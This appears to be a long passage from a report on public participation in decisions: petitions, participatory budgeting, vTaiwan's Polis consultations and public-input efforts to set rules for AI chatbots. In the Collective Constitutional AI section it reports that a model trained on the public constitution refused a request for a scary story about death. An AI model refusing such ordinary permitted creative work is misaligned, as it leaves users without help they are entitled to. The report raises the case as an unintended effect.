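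An elected mandate is a better reason to reject a petition against a policy when the manifesto explicitly promised that policy, because the government is then doing what it told voters it would do. But in its reply to the digital ID petition, the government cited a manifesto commitment to modernize government, which few voters can have read as a promise of digital ID.

The Spanish results also weaken the general defense that councils choose mainly on legality and cost. If they did, internal support would matter little once cost was taken into account, but it had the largest effect of any characteristic in the study. This isn't proof of bad faith, since officials may support proposals because they are good. But if a council mostly carries out its own ideas, asking the public for proposals serves little purpose.

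In interviews, some UK petitioners have counted publicity, public awareness and access to politicians as achievements, even when the government refused their request. In Germany, a few petitioners valued the chance to recruit supporters, but petitioners whose requests had at least partly succeeded were much more satisfied. Petitions also sometimes influence the political agenda. The UK introduced a tax on sugary drinks after a petition called for one, although the ruling party had previously opposed it.

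Agenda influence is a poor test of success because people can claim it for almost any failed petition. A fairer test would be to ask organizers beforehand what they would count as success short of getting their way, such as a committee inquiry or a change in another party's manifesto, and then check whether it happened. In the evidence from 2017 to 2019, qualifying for a parliamentary debate did not measurably improve a request's chance of being granted.

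### Ring-fenced money and unbuilt projects

Participatory budgeting had the best record in Spain. Three to seven years after people had made their choices, councils had fully carried out an estimated 51% of proposals, changed or partly carried out 30% and rejected 19%. The 51% figure is close to a delivery rate for winning projects, because the proposals were the official results of their processes.

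Font and colleagues suggest two reasons this is better than the 30% for other processes. First, the council has already set the money aside for whatever participants choose, so a winning project doesn't have to compete with the rest of the budget. Second, participants often oversee the work, and officials are less likely to drop a project when people are watching. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them separately.

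In Brazil, reserving a budget didn't guarantee that projects were finished. In another chapter of the book edited by Jacquet and colleagues, Paolo Spada reports that most cities with participatory budgets got into trouble by building some of the winning projects and letting the others pile up. A city that builds 60 of the 100 projects residents choose each year can hold 60 opening ceremonies a year and still have 200 unbuilt projects after five years.

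Spada compared Brazilian cities with more than 50,000 residents before and after they adopted participatory budgeting. The clearest effect was to improve the mayor's chances of re-election, but this faded over time. He thinks this is most likely because early projects make a city government look responsive, while unmet demands accumulate later. If so, mayors have a strong incentive to launch a participatory budget and a weaker one to finish the promised projects.

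Cities can also set aside very little money for participatory budgeting. Spada's best guess is that the most developed Brazilian processes influenced about 20% of city investment and the least developed about 1%. Noveck and colleagues report that Madrid puts €50 million to €100 million a year into its participatory budget, but their evaluation didn't cover that part of the platform, so it doesn't show how many winning projects the city built.

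Anyone who publishes a delivery rate should say which years' winning projects it covers and how long the city has had to build them. If projects take two years and a city counts only last year's winners, its rate will be close to zero even if it eventually builds every one. If the city combines ten years of winners, projects finished long ago can hide a sharp recent drop in delivery. The most useful figure would be the share of each year's winners that the city had finished after, say, three years.

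Ring-fencing money suits projects such as playgrounds and bike lanes, but it has no obvious equivalent for a change in the law or a rule about how an AI model should behave, because neither is paid for from a fund that a host can set aside.

### A duty to give reasons

In another chapter of the same book, José Luis Fernández-Martínez, Joan Font and Graham Smith returned to the Spanish data to see how often councils explained why they had rejected or changed a proposal. Of 276 proposals that councils had changed or not carried out, about two-thirds had no public explanation. Councils explained 34% of their rejections and 31% of their changes. The researchers recorded only whether an explanation existed, so some of the explanations may have been poor.

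Richer councils gave reasons more often, as did coalition governments and councils more than two years from an election. Support from groups outside the council raised the probability of an explanation by around 30 percentage points, so people who are less able to organize are also less likely to hear why their proposals were rejected.

In 2017 the researchers asked 140 people who had provided information for the study why councils stayed silent, and 55% replied. Most were public servants. More than three-quarters agreed that one cause was the lack of a procedure for following up proposals, and 68% blamed changes of government. One said that for political reasons nobody wants "to leave in writing something that is not going to be done".

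A legal duty to reply would fix the missing procedure. The UK already has a version of this for large petitions, under which the government has 21 days to respond and the Petitions Committee can ask it to reconsider an inadequate answer. This guarantees a reply, but 78% of the petitions still failed. Similarly, Spain's advisory councils, permanent bodies made up mostly of associations, were the most likely to receive explanations, yet authorities carried out relatively few of their proposals.

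Reasons are still useful because residents who learn that their proposal is unlawful can rewrite it, and those who learn that it costs too much can look for outside money, which helped considerably in Spain. A written reason also gives journalists and opposition politicians something to check. A duty to reply would work best if the host had to say which objection applied and give the legal rule or estimated cost behind it, rather than just acknowledge the proposal.

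### Tracking proposals in public

Porto Alegre built tracking into its original participatory budget. Residents elected representatives every year to oversee the winning projects, and the mayor and senior officials had to account for progress at open meetings around the city. Many European cities that copied the budget left out the tracking.

France tried something similar with its citizens' convention on climate, a recruited panel whose members met again some months later to judge the government's response, but that was too early to see what the government would finally carry out. The German-speaking region of Belgium is better equipped for this because its permanent citizens' council can keep following up after each panel has ended. Nobody has yet shown that any of these arrangements raises the share of proposals carried out, though the people Font and his co-authors surveyed clearly thought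 the lack of tracking was a problem. Spada would go further and give citizens an auditing system that could take organizers to court.

A good public tracker would list every proposal with its current status, the department responsible and the reason for any change or refusal. It should also record whether the host had already planned to do what was proposed. If hosts published their plans before inviting proposals, anyone could repeat Vrydagh's comparison without guessing what officials had intended.

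Updating a public list whenever a council made a decision would take a clerk little work compared with finding out later what happened to each proposal. Font and colleagues needed 162 interviews to establish what had happened to 611 proposals, and still had to set some aside because their informants disagreed. Such a list would have spared them most of that work.

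## vTaiwan: broad agreement without a duty to act

vTaiwan, the consultation process run by Taiwan's g0v volunteers, looks for proposals that both sides of a dispute support, which a government should find harder to refuse. It has found such proposals several times. The government has acted on some of them but is free to ignore them.

### From an occupied parliament to a consultation

On March 18, 2014, students and civic groups occupied Taiwan's parliament to protest a trade agreement with China that they said had received too little scrutiny. The occupation lasted 24 days and became known as the Sunflower Movement. According to *The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025), the programmer Audrey Tang, a well-known member of g0v, ran Ethernet cables into the building so the occupiers could broadcast their discussions.

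According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to a g0v hackathon that December and asked for volunteers to build a platform where the whole nation could discuss policy. The volunteers built vTaiwan, which took on its first topics in 2015. Tang became digital minister the following year.

vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) divides the process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. First, volunteers, officials and interested groups define the problem, online and in person, which has taken anywhere from a few weeks to a year. Next, anyone can vote on statements in Polis. The people most affected then discuss the results face to face with officials, and volunteers publish transcripts. In the last stage, the government may turn the results into a bill or regulation.

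### How Polis finds agreement

A Polis participant sees one short statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which Tang says leaves trolls little reason to post.

In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe how their software puts votes in a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.

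With 100 statements, each person's votes are a list of 100 numbers, which nobody can draw. Polis uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which participants differ most, and keeps the top two as the axes of a map. People who vote alike end up close together. The averages in the gaps pull people who voted little toward the center, so Polis moves each person outward by a factor of:

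√(number of statements ÷ number the person voted on)

Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves to twice their original distance from the center.

The software then sorts people on the map into groups of near neighbors. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly. Finally, it gives every statement a consensus score:

consensus score = product over all groups of (1 + agree votes in the group) ÷ (2 + all votes in the group)

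The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with a single agree vote from scoring 100%. With no votes, each group's fraction is one half.

Suppose 98 people in one group and 18 in another vote on two statements:

| Statement | Large group agreeing | Small group agreeing | Overall support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Uber | 97 of 98 | 1 of 18 | 84% | 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 |
| Require insurance | 69 of 98 | 13 of 18 | 71% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

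The ban would come first in an ordinary vote, but insurance wins easily under the consensus score because both groups mostly support it. The score reduces the harm when one side turns out in larger numbers, but it doesn't help people who never joined or were too few to form a group.

It also makes the result depend on how the software divides participants into groups. If Polis treated all 116 people as one group, the ban would score 0.84 and insurance 0.70. The software always looks for at least two groups, even when opinion forms a smooth spectrum. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) collected the votes from 119 Polis conversations, most with several hundred participants. Polis had reported exactly two groups in about three-quarters of the conversations.

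Gelauff then ran the grouping again on the final votes. He got the same number of groups as Polis in only 70 of the 112 conversations he could compare. Polis starts each update from the groups it found last time, so the groups depend on the order in which votes arrive, and nobody can reproduce them from the final votes alone. Gelauff doesn't claim that his groups are more accurate. But different groups can change which statements rank highest, so he advises organizers to do their own analysis once voting closes.

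People also spend less time on a Polis conversation than the word "deliberation" suggests. A typical first visit lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants are known to have returned. Most people therefore never saw the statements added after their first visit.

### The Uber consultation

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and soon met fierce opposition from taxi drivers. Several government departments asked vTaiwan to take up the dispute, and voting ran from mid-July to mid-August 2015.

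The organizers invited Uber drivers, taxi drivers and passengers, and paid for Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different parts of the country. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, count 1,737 participants, who cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports more than 4,500 participants and does not explain the difference. Moderators removed about half of the statements and the software dropped people who had cast few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

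Small and colleagues say that the organizers stopped recruiting once they had at least as many people as a typical opinion poll. But these participants had chosen to join, unlike a poll's respondents, and the balance between the pro-Uber and anti-Uber groups shifted during the month. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that the anti-Uber group was about twice as large as the pro-Uber group within the first few days. Moats and Tseng found that the pro-Uber group appeared to be larger by the end.

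Almost all participants approved of seven statements, including calls for a fair regulatory regime, for registering private passenger vehicles, and for letting drivers work for several fleets and platforms. Participants also broadly supported compulsory liability insurance.

Some of this agreement was easier to reach than it looks. The organizers had asked whether UberX, Uber's cheaper service, needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. People who want "fair" rules can still disagree about that. Small and colleagues note that a subject could unite or divide participants depending on the wording. For example, the anti-Uber group rejected a claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. The statements on registration, insurance and working for several fleets were more useful because an official could write them into a regulation.

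After a two-hour public meeting, Tang took the results into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. The government then adopted new regulations along similar lines. Moats and Tseng report that the transport ministry revised several clauses, but they don't list them. Bertelsmann Stiftung says only that many of the proposals passed. It is fair to call the consultation influential, but these accounts don't show how many of the seven statements became law.

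### What the moderators and the software contributed

Moats and Tseng went through the Uber discussion day by day and found that the organizers played a larger role than in the popular version of the story. In that version, two hostile camps saw each other on the map and started writing statements that both could accept.

A moderator posted the first ten statements two weeks before voting officially opened, including one that Uber drivers should have insurance and another that taxi and Uber drivers should be able to work for different taxi companies. Both closely resemble points that later won broad agreement. Participants voted for those points, so the agreement was real, but they didn't discover that common ground by themselves.

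The moderator also deleted and rewrote statements. On the second day, several participants complained that the government had ordered Uber to suspend its business but failed to enforce the order. Four of these statements disappeared, possibly because they were too long. A shorter one, probably written by the moderator, said that the government should try to suspend Uber's business and that citizens didn't have to give their opinions on the matter. It received more disagree votes than any other statement. It combined two claims, though Polis statements are supposed to contain only one, so someone who wanted Uber suspended but welcomed the consultation had no good way to vote.

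Heavy moderation is common on Polis. In the conversations Gelauff studied, organizers rejected about 45% of all submitted statements, although the rate in a typical conversation was lower. Polis doesn't tell people whether a moderator has accepted or rejected their statement. Some removal is necessary, because a participant who votes on 30 statements shouldn't use ten of those votes on duplicates. But a moderator who removes statements is also filtering proposals before anyone votes on them, as city officials do in participatory budgeting.

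The software sorted people into four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two by the third. Soon afterwards, participants' statements turned to praising or criticising Uber as a company. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two opposing camps hardened the division, but they say it's impossible to know whether the grouping caused the change or reflected a split that was already forming. Their maps leave out disagree votes, which makes the two sides look closer than they were. A Polis data scientist had to recompute the daily groups, and Gelauff's findings suggest that the recomputed groups may differ from the ones participants saw. An experiment that hid the map from a random half of participants would show much more clearly whether it hardened the division.

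### Where the 26 laws and 200,000 people come from

Beth Noveck, whose team evaluated Decide Madrid, writes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that over 200,000 people helped craft 26 pieces of national legislation through vTaiwan. Yang and Bachmann (2025) repeat both numbers in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, but neither they nor Noveck explain who counted or how.

The number 26 probably began as a count of topics. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2018 that, according to vTaiwan's website, people had used the process in 26 cases and 80% of them had led to "decisive government action". That would be about 21 cases, and government action need not mean a law. *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by members of the community, lists 29 topics, three of which are parts of a single rewrite of the company law.

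The list also includes online alcohol sales, a case that counts as a success only under some definitions. In March 2016 about 450 people took up a dispute that had lasted four years. They agreed to limit sales to a few platforms, require payment by credit card and have buyers collect their orders at convenience stores, where staff could check their ages. By late April a draft bill was on its way to parliament. Tsai Ing-wen then became president, and her government withdrew all pending bills, including this one. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists the case among vTaiwan's achievements because the two sides settled their disagreement, but it would count as rejected by the standard applied to the Spanish proposals.

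Other cases did produce laws. A bill on closely held companies came out of the process, and parliament passed it. vTaiwan also helped bring about the law that created Taiwan's "fintech sandbox", which lets firms test new financial services under looser rules.

Officials can keep an issue off vTaiwan, so the cases are mostly ones where they already wanted help. That selection could raise the 80% figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how far the public can move a reluctant government.

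The figure of 200,000 participants is harder to explain. If all 26 cases had drawn as many people as Moats and Tseng count for Uber, the total would be about 45,000. Even with Bertelsmann Stiftung's higher figure for Uber, it would be about 117,000, and the alcohol case drew only 450. The 200,000 may include people who visited the website or watched a broadcast, and it may count the same person several times. That figure was already circulating in 2018, so either hardly anyone has joined since or people are still repeating an old number.

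### After 2018

Jason Hsu, who helped create vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" in 2018 because the government didn't have to follow its results. He later told the Daily Beast, in remarks Noveck quotes, that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018, and that legislators didn't take it seriously for the same reason.

The community's list fits his account of the decline. Of its 29 topics, 23 date from 2015 to 2017, none from 2018 and only five from later years, while one has no date. Two of those five were plans for 2024. The change of government in 2016 can't be the whole explanation, because vTaiwan took on seven topics in 2017.

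The choice of topics probably mattered too. President Tsai's government used vTaiwan only for digital issues, reasoning that people who care about them are comfortable with online discussion. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, argued that the government could have tried it on pensions or labor law, which matter to many more people. He warned that the process would create only a pretense of openness if officials ignored the results. Karen Yu, a ruling-party legislator, told MIT Technology Review that vTaiwan wasn't a big priority for the government and had at times come close to ending.

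A bill before parliament in late 2018 would have required the government to "support" open discussion of digital issues. Nobody had settled what "support" meant, and Hsu's later complaint suggests that the bill did not lead to a binding duty.

In 2023 vTaiwan took part in OpenAI's program on democratic input to AI. In December 2024, with the organization that manages Taiwan's internet addresses, it held a consultation on what the country should consider when regulating AI. Yang and Bachmann, who advised the organizers, report that 104 people voted on Polis and 44 came to a workshop in Taipei. Workshop participants rated divisive statements before and after discussing them, so the organizers could see whether anyone had changed their mind. This is a good way to find out what discussion adds, but the participants were self-selected and nobody recorded their age, sex or occupation. Polis sorted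 the 104 voters into five groups averaging about 21 people, so a few more voters could have changed the groupings.

The workshop also came too late for the official consultation on Taiwan's AI law, which had closed three months earlier, on September 13, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legislative Yuan adopted Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence including data protection regulation*. Parliament didn't pass the law until December 2025, so officials had time to use the workshop's results, but Yang and Bachmann published too early to know whether officials did.

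vTaiwan's own account of its work, last updated in December 2023, doesn't answer Hsu. It describes the community as a "shadow government", counts more than 28 cases and again says that 80% led to decisive action. The community's presentation from the same month proposes using AI to find people with a stake in an issue, summarize what each group thinks and remove hate speech. Those tools might improve the discussion, but they wouldn't make a ministry respond to it. One line in the presentation comes closer to dealing with Hsu's complaint. It says that whoever starts a discussion should "sign up to the result" by a specific date. If a ministry made that promise publicly before the voting began, it would at least be embarrassing to break.

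### Join and the participation officers

Taiwan's government opened its own platform, Join, in February 2015. Petitioners have 60 days to collect 5,000 signatures, and the responsible agency then has two months to answer them point by point. The Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis, says in *vTaiwan* that a government unit runs vTaiwan and that officials must take part. According to other accounts, g0v's volunteers run vTaiwan, and the Project's description fits Join much better.

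In Join's early years, the staff who dealt with petitions changed from one meeting to the next and had little time for the work. Many petitions also needed several ministries to cooperate. In November 2016 the premier told every agency to appoint at least one participation officer, a civil servant who would deal with petitioners and other ministries. The network of officers covers 32 ministries and required no new staff.

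The officers meet every month and vote on which petitions deserve a workshop. For each petition they choose, an officer spends one to three months interviewing the petitioner and others with a stake in the issue. Then they all spend a day working on the problem together. Berman and colleagues describe a designer's 2017 petition that called the tax filing system "explosively user-hostile". The finance ministry invited critics to help redesign it, and the new version opened before the next tax season. In a later poll, 77% of people who filed online said filing took them 20 minutes or less.

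Another petition, from a 16-year-old student, asked for a ban on single-use utensils. Manufacturers at the workshop explained that they had gone into the business when disposable utensils helped protect people from hepatitis B, and that they were now looking for new materials. From July 2019, about 8,000 businesses and institutions could no longer give plastic straws to customers eating in. This was much narrower than the student's request, but the government estimated that it removed 100 million straws a year.

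Join sometimes uses Polis too, and one case shows how a search for agreement can replace the original request. A petition proposed caning for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse, and more than 10,000 people voted. They split into those in favor, those against and those who thought caning too mild. The statements with the widest support were about prevention, such as alcohol locks for cars. MIT Technology Review presents this as a sign that people had realized they were asking the wrong question. Supporters of caning might say that the method dropped their proposal, since a statement that one group firmly rejects has little chance of winning.

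Join reaches far more people than vTaiwan, with nearly five million users by 2018, but its users aren't representative of the country. In a 2020 survey, 83% of active users were between 20 and 49, and 76% had at least a bachelor's degree.

About 2% of petitions reach the threshold, and even those aren't guaranteed a workshop. By the end of 2020, 210 petitions had reached it and the government had held 80 workshops. If every workshop had dealt with a different one of these petitions, 38% of them would have had one. The true share is lower, because ministries can also propose topics. Officers choose which petitions they consider suitable, which gives officials another chance to favor ideas they already like.

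The officers make it more likely that someone in the right ministry has understood a request before answering it, though the ministry can still refuse. Berman and colleagues think the model works best on issues that aren't heavily disputed, such as tax forms. Shu Yang Lin, one of Berman's co-authors, co-founded the government unit that designed the network. Berman and colleagues describe three workshops that led to changes, one of which began with a ministry's own request, but don't say how many of the other 77 led to changes. Volunteers broadcast and transcribed the workshops for the public, so a researcher could follow up all 80, as Font and his colleagues did with the Spanish proposals.

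## How the public has been asked to specify AI behavior

vTaiwan's way of picking proposals, which favors statements that opposing groups both support, has also picked rules for an AI model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, used Polis to collect rules from about 1,000 Americans. They then trained a model on the result. Other companies have since asked people to rank a chatbot's answers, or to discuss proposals for a weekend.

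### Collective Constitutional AI

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to have read about and discussed generative AI recently, because pilot rounds without this condition drew more spam. The request read, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*).

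Participants could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the number of votes per statement.)

The researchers turned the statements into rules in five steps:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything a constitution couldn't deliver, such as a duty to report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.
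2. They ranked these by Polis's consensus score, here the product of the agreement rates in two opinion groups.
3. They split the statements into separate ideas and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 95, the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged statements that made the same point.
5. They reworded each one as an instruction for comparing responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

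The result was a public constitution of 75 principles. Under the third step, a statement needed a consensus score of about 0.723, or roughly 85% agreement in both groups. A statement that 80% of each group supported would have scored 0.64 and been left out. The researchers chose the threshold to make the two constitutions similar in length, so that they could compare the models fairly, rather than because of any pattern in the votes. That is sensible in an experiment, but it meant that the length of Anthropic's existing constitution determined how many of the public's statements were included.

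The researchers counted about 50% overlap in ideas between the two constitutions. Some of that overlap comes from the 21 starting statements they supplied themselves. At least nine of these are recognizable in the public constitution, including five of the seven adapted from Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues think the starting statements made little difference, since participants had 275 statements to vote on. Participants did endorse the nine, but that is weaker evidence of shared values than if they had proposed the same rules unprompted.

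The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of them describe what the model should do than what it should avoid. One asks for the response with "the least jealousy towards humans", which suggests that the researchers did not tidy up the public's wording.

Participants never had to say which principle should take priority when two conflict. For example, principle 72 favors going along with the user's questions "without filter", while principle 66 prohibits advice on unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

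### What the public's rules did to the model

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and those choices guide further training. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one. They kept everything else the same, including the data, number of training steps and random seeds, so any systematic difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

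The models were almost equally capable. On a broad test of knowledge, the public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly and the standard model 72.4%. On school math problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The principle about disabled people may explain the larger improvement, though the researchers didn't test principles separately.

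People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard one for harmlessness. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means they would choose the standard model about 53% of the time, and it was barely statistically significant.

The public model resembled Americans slightly less than the standard model did on a test that compares a model's answers with US opinion polls. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, it may have been doing what participants asked, since many wanted an impartial chatbot. People don't necessarily want a chatbot to have the same opinions they do, so similarity to opinion polls is a poor measure of whether it follows their wishes.

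Some effects were probably not what participants intended. The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model refused. The principle's supporters may have been thinking of a chatbot that threatens its users, rather than one that writes horror on request. Nobody showed them an example, so there is no way to know. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

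The principles were written as a list because Anthropic's own were. In January 2026 Anthropic moved Claude away from a simple list, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026). The new constitution is 79 pages long, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Repeating the exercise would require a new way to fit public input into that document.

### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

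For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, to judge concrete cases. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and gave their reasons. Participants had to read English but could explain their rankings in their own language.

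Three of the four answers came from a model that OpenAI had told to reflect different opinions about how to respond. The fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then in use. Participants therefore had a real choice, but only among answers from OpenAI's models.

To compare participants' rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the Spec and ranks the same four answers by how well they fit it. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, random rankings would agree 50% of the time, and 80% would be about five of the six possible pairs.

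The figure measures how often people agreed with one model's reading of the Spec. As OpenAI points out, that model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the text. It might have matched participants fairly well even without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec and comparing the agreement rates.

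Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Turning a ranking into a rule requires someone to work out the general principle behind it. OpenAI tried two ways of doing this. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then applied each revised version, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it.

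The researcher picked up things the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher can read hundreds of thousands of rankings, so a larger study would have to rely more on the automated method. That method rewards changes that improve the ranker's predictions, but a rule can predict people's choices even if they wouldn't endorse it.

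The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some and set others aside. Participants never saw the Spec or the final proposals, so nobody asked them whether they approved of the rules drawn from their answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what participants meant. Alongside a previous version of the Spec, OpenAI had described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behavior, so putting draft rules to the public is evidently feasible.

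### Criteria for a good answer

The same participants also told OpenAI what a good answer should contain. After each ranking, they rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should firmly avoid this) to 10 (the model should definitely do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*).

Language models removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. OpenAI published these as CoVal-full, along with a shorter version, CoVal-core, that has at most four compatible criteria per prompt. A language model merged and selected the criteria for CoVal-core, and people reviewed the results.

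To score an answer with CoVal-full, the researchers add up the criteria it meets, each weighted as follows:

weight = average rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated it)

They then divide by the highest score an answer could get. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 has the same weight, because nobody else saw it. One enthusiastic author therefore has as much influence as 16 moderately favorable people, but only on a single prompt.

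CoVal-core, the shorter version, uses equal weights but drops much of the disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, CoVal-full has favorable ratings both for avoiding religious commentary and for including relevant Islamic context. An answer can hardly do both, and CoVal-core keeps neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

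The selected criteria aren't always compatible either. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". The core criteria require the model not to express personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are morally as legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5-Chat received credit for both, although its answer stressed kindness, left a blank for the family's own belief and never said that the relationships were morally equal. Each prompt has only four criteria, so one doubtful judgment changes the score by a quarter.

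To test the scores, OpenAI had 685 of the original participants and 297 new people rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, ordering about three-quarters of the pairs correctly. These results are good evidence that the criteria capture something people care about, and that individuals still differ a lot.

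The GPT-5 models that Hitzig and colleagues scored generally met about two of the four core criteria. The researchers present CoVal as a tool for diagnosis and research and caution against treating its scores as a measure of quality. Participants never rated one another's written criteria, so OpenAI can't tell whether one person's criterion would have won wide support. Rating other people's contributions is the main activity in Polis.

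### An open call for priorities

*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot that Chatham House, a British think tank, ran with vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization. The team was one of ten that OpenAI funded to try out democratic input to AI. It had no recruitment budget, so it recruited mostly by open invitation, through a website, newsletters, social media and its own contacts. It counted 528 people in an international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan. Of these, a little over 700 took part in the online consultations.

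The international group first used Polis to decide what AI governance should deal with. Its members voted on 389 statements, and at least 70% of voters took the same side on 307. Popular statements called for transparency, public education and attention to AI's energy use, goals that few people oppose in general terms.

The organizers then asked whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights should change with the local law or culture. In the youth group, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement. Devine and colleagues conclude that consensus on broad questions may break down on narrower ones. They may be right, but the Taiwanese group reached 70% agreement on 43 of 75 statements about the same question, so differences between the groups or in the wording of the statements could explain much of the drop.

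The young participants also supported positions that can conflict. They voted 207 to 55 against having ChatGPT answer questions about women's rights differently in different countries, but 144 to 106 in favor of having AI tools reflect local traditions in very religious countries. A developer would have to choose between these views whenever a tradition restricts what women may do. In the two-day online vote, participants judged each statement separately and weren't asked to resolve the conflict.

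Language models helped group and summarize the statements, and analysts checked the results. About 40 people in Taiwan also met in person, which narrowed the discussion to a few main points. The organizers sent the findings to OpenAI and published them. They acknowledge that the pilot had no decision-maker at the end, which is also vTaiwan's weakness.

### Discussion before the survey

In October 2023, Meta held a weekend discussion with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how chatbots should treat their users. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab designed the event as a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. Meta's Kris Rose told Democracy Technologies that, as far as he knew, no company had used this model before.

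*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part in the forum. The organizers invited 3,974 of them, and 39% of those attended. They kept the rest as a control group to check whether opinions would have changed without the discussions. In that group, 1,108 people completed both surveys.

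Participants received arguments for and against 38 proposals. They discussed the proposals in small video groups, where software managed speaking turns and prompted quiet members to speak. Each group also prepared questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

Some opinions changed a lot. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to remind users that it was a bot every time it replied fell from 34% before the event to 19% afterwards, while more people preferred occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. Opposition to using someone's past conversations without telling them rose from 36% to 52% in the United States and from 49% to 62% in Germany. At least 78% in every country supported using past conversations if users knew about it and could see and delete their history.

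The forum also asked about local values and included a compromise among the options. After discussion, 61% to 70% of participants in each country agreed that chatbots should draw on perspectives from the user's national organizations unless these conflicted with human rights or marginalized some groups. Without that exception, support was between 30% and 44%. The young people in Recursive Public might have accepted a similar compromise, but the two groups answered different questions, and only Meta's participants discussed theirs first.

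In all four countries, participants viewed AI more positively afterward, by 4 to 9 percentage points. They may have learned more about what chatbots can do, and an advisory committee had checked the briefing materials. But a company has an interest in how a briefing describes its product, so outside checks matter more here than in an exercise where people only vote.

Participants could question the experts about the 38 proposals, but nobody asked them to suggest others. Collective Constitutional AI had the opposite weakness, since participants could add rules but didn't have to hear arguments against them.

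### Forums on agents and wearables

By late 2025, companies were asking the public about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. In November, 503 people in the United States and India joined a deliberative poll on the subject. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists six participating companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* found that participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent protected their privacy or needed approval before finalizing anything. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from their location or language. Asking users gives a developer a third way to handle local values, though it is easier to apply to etiquette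 than to a dispute over someone else's rights.

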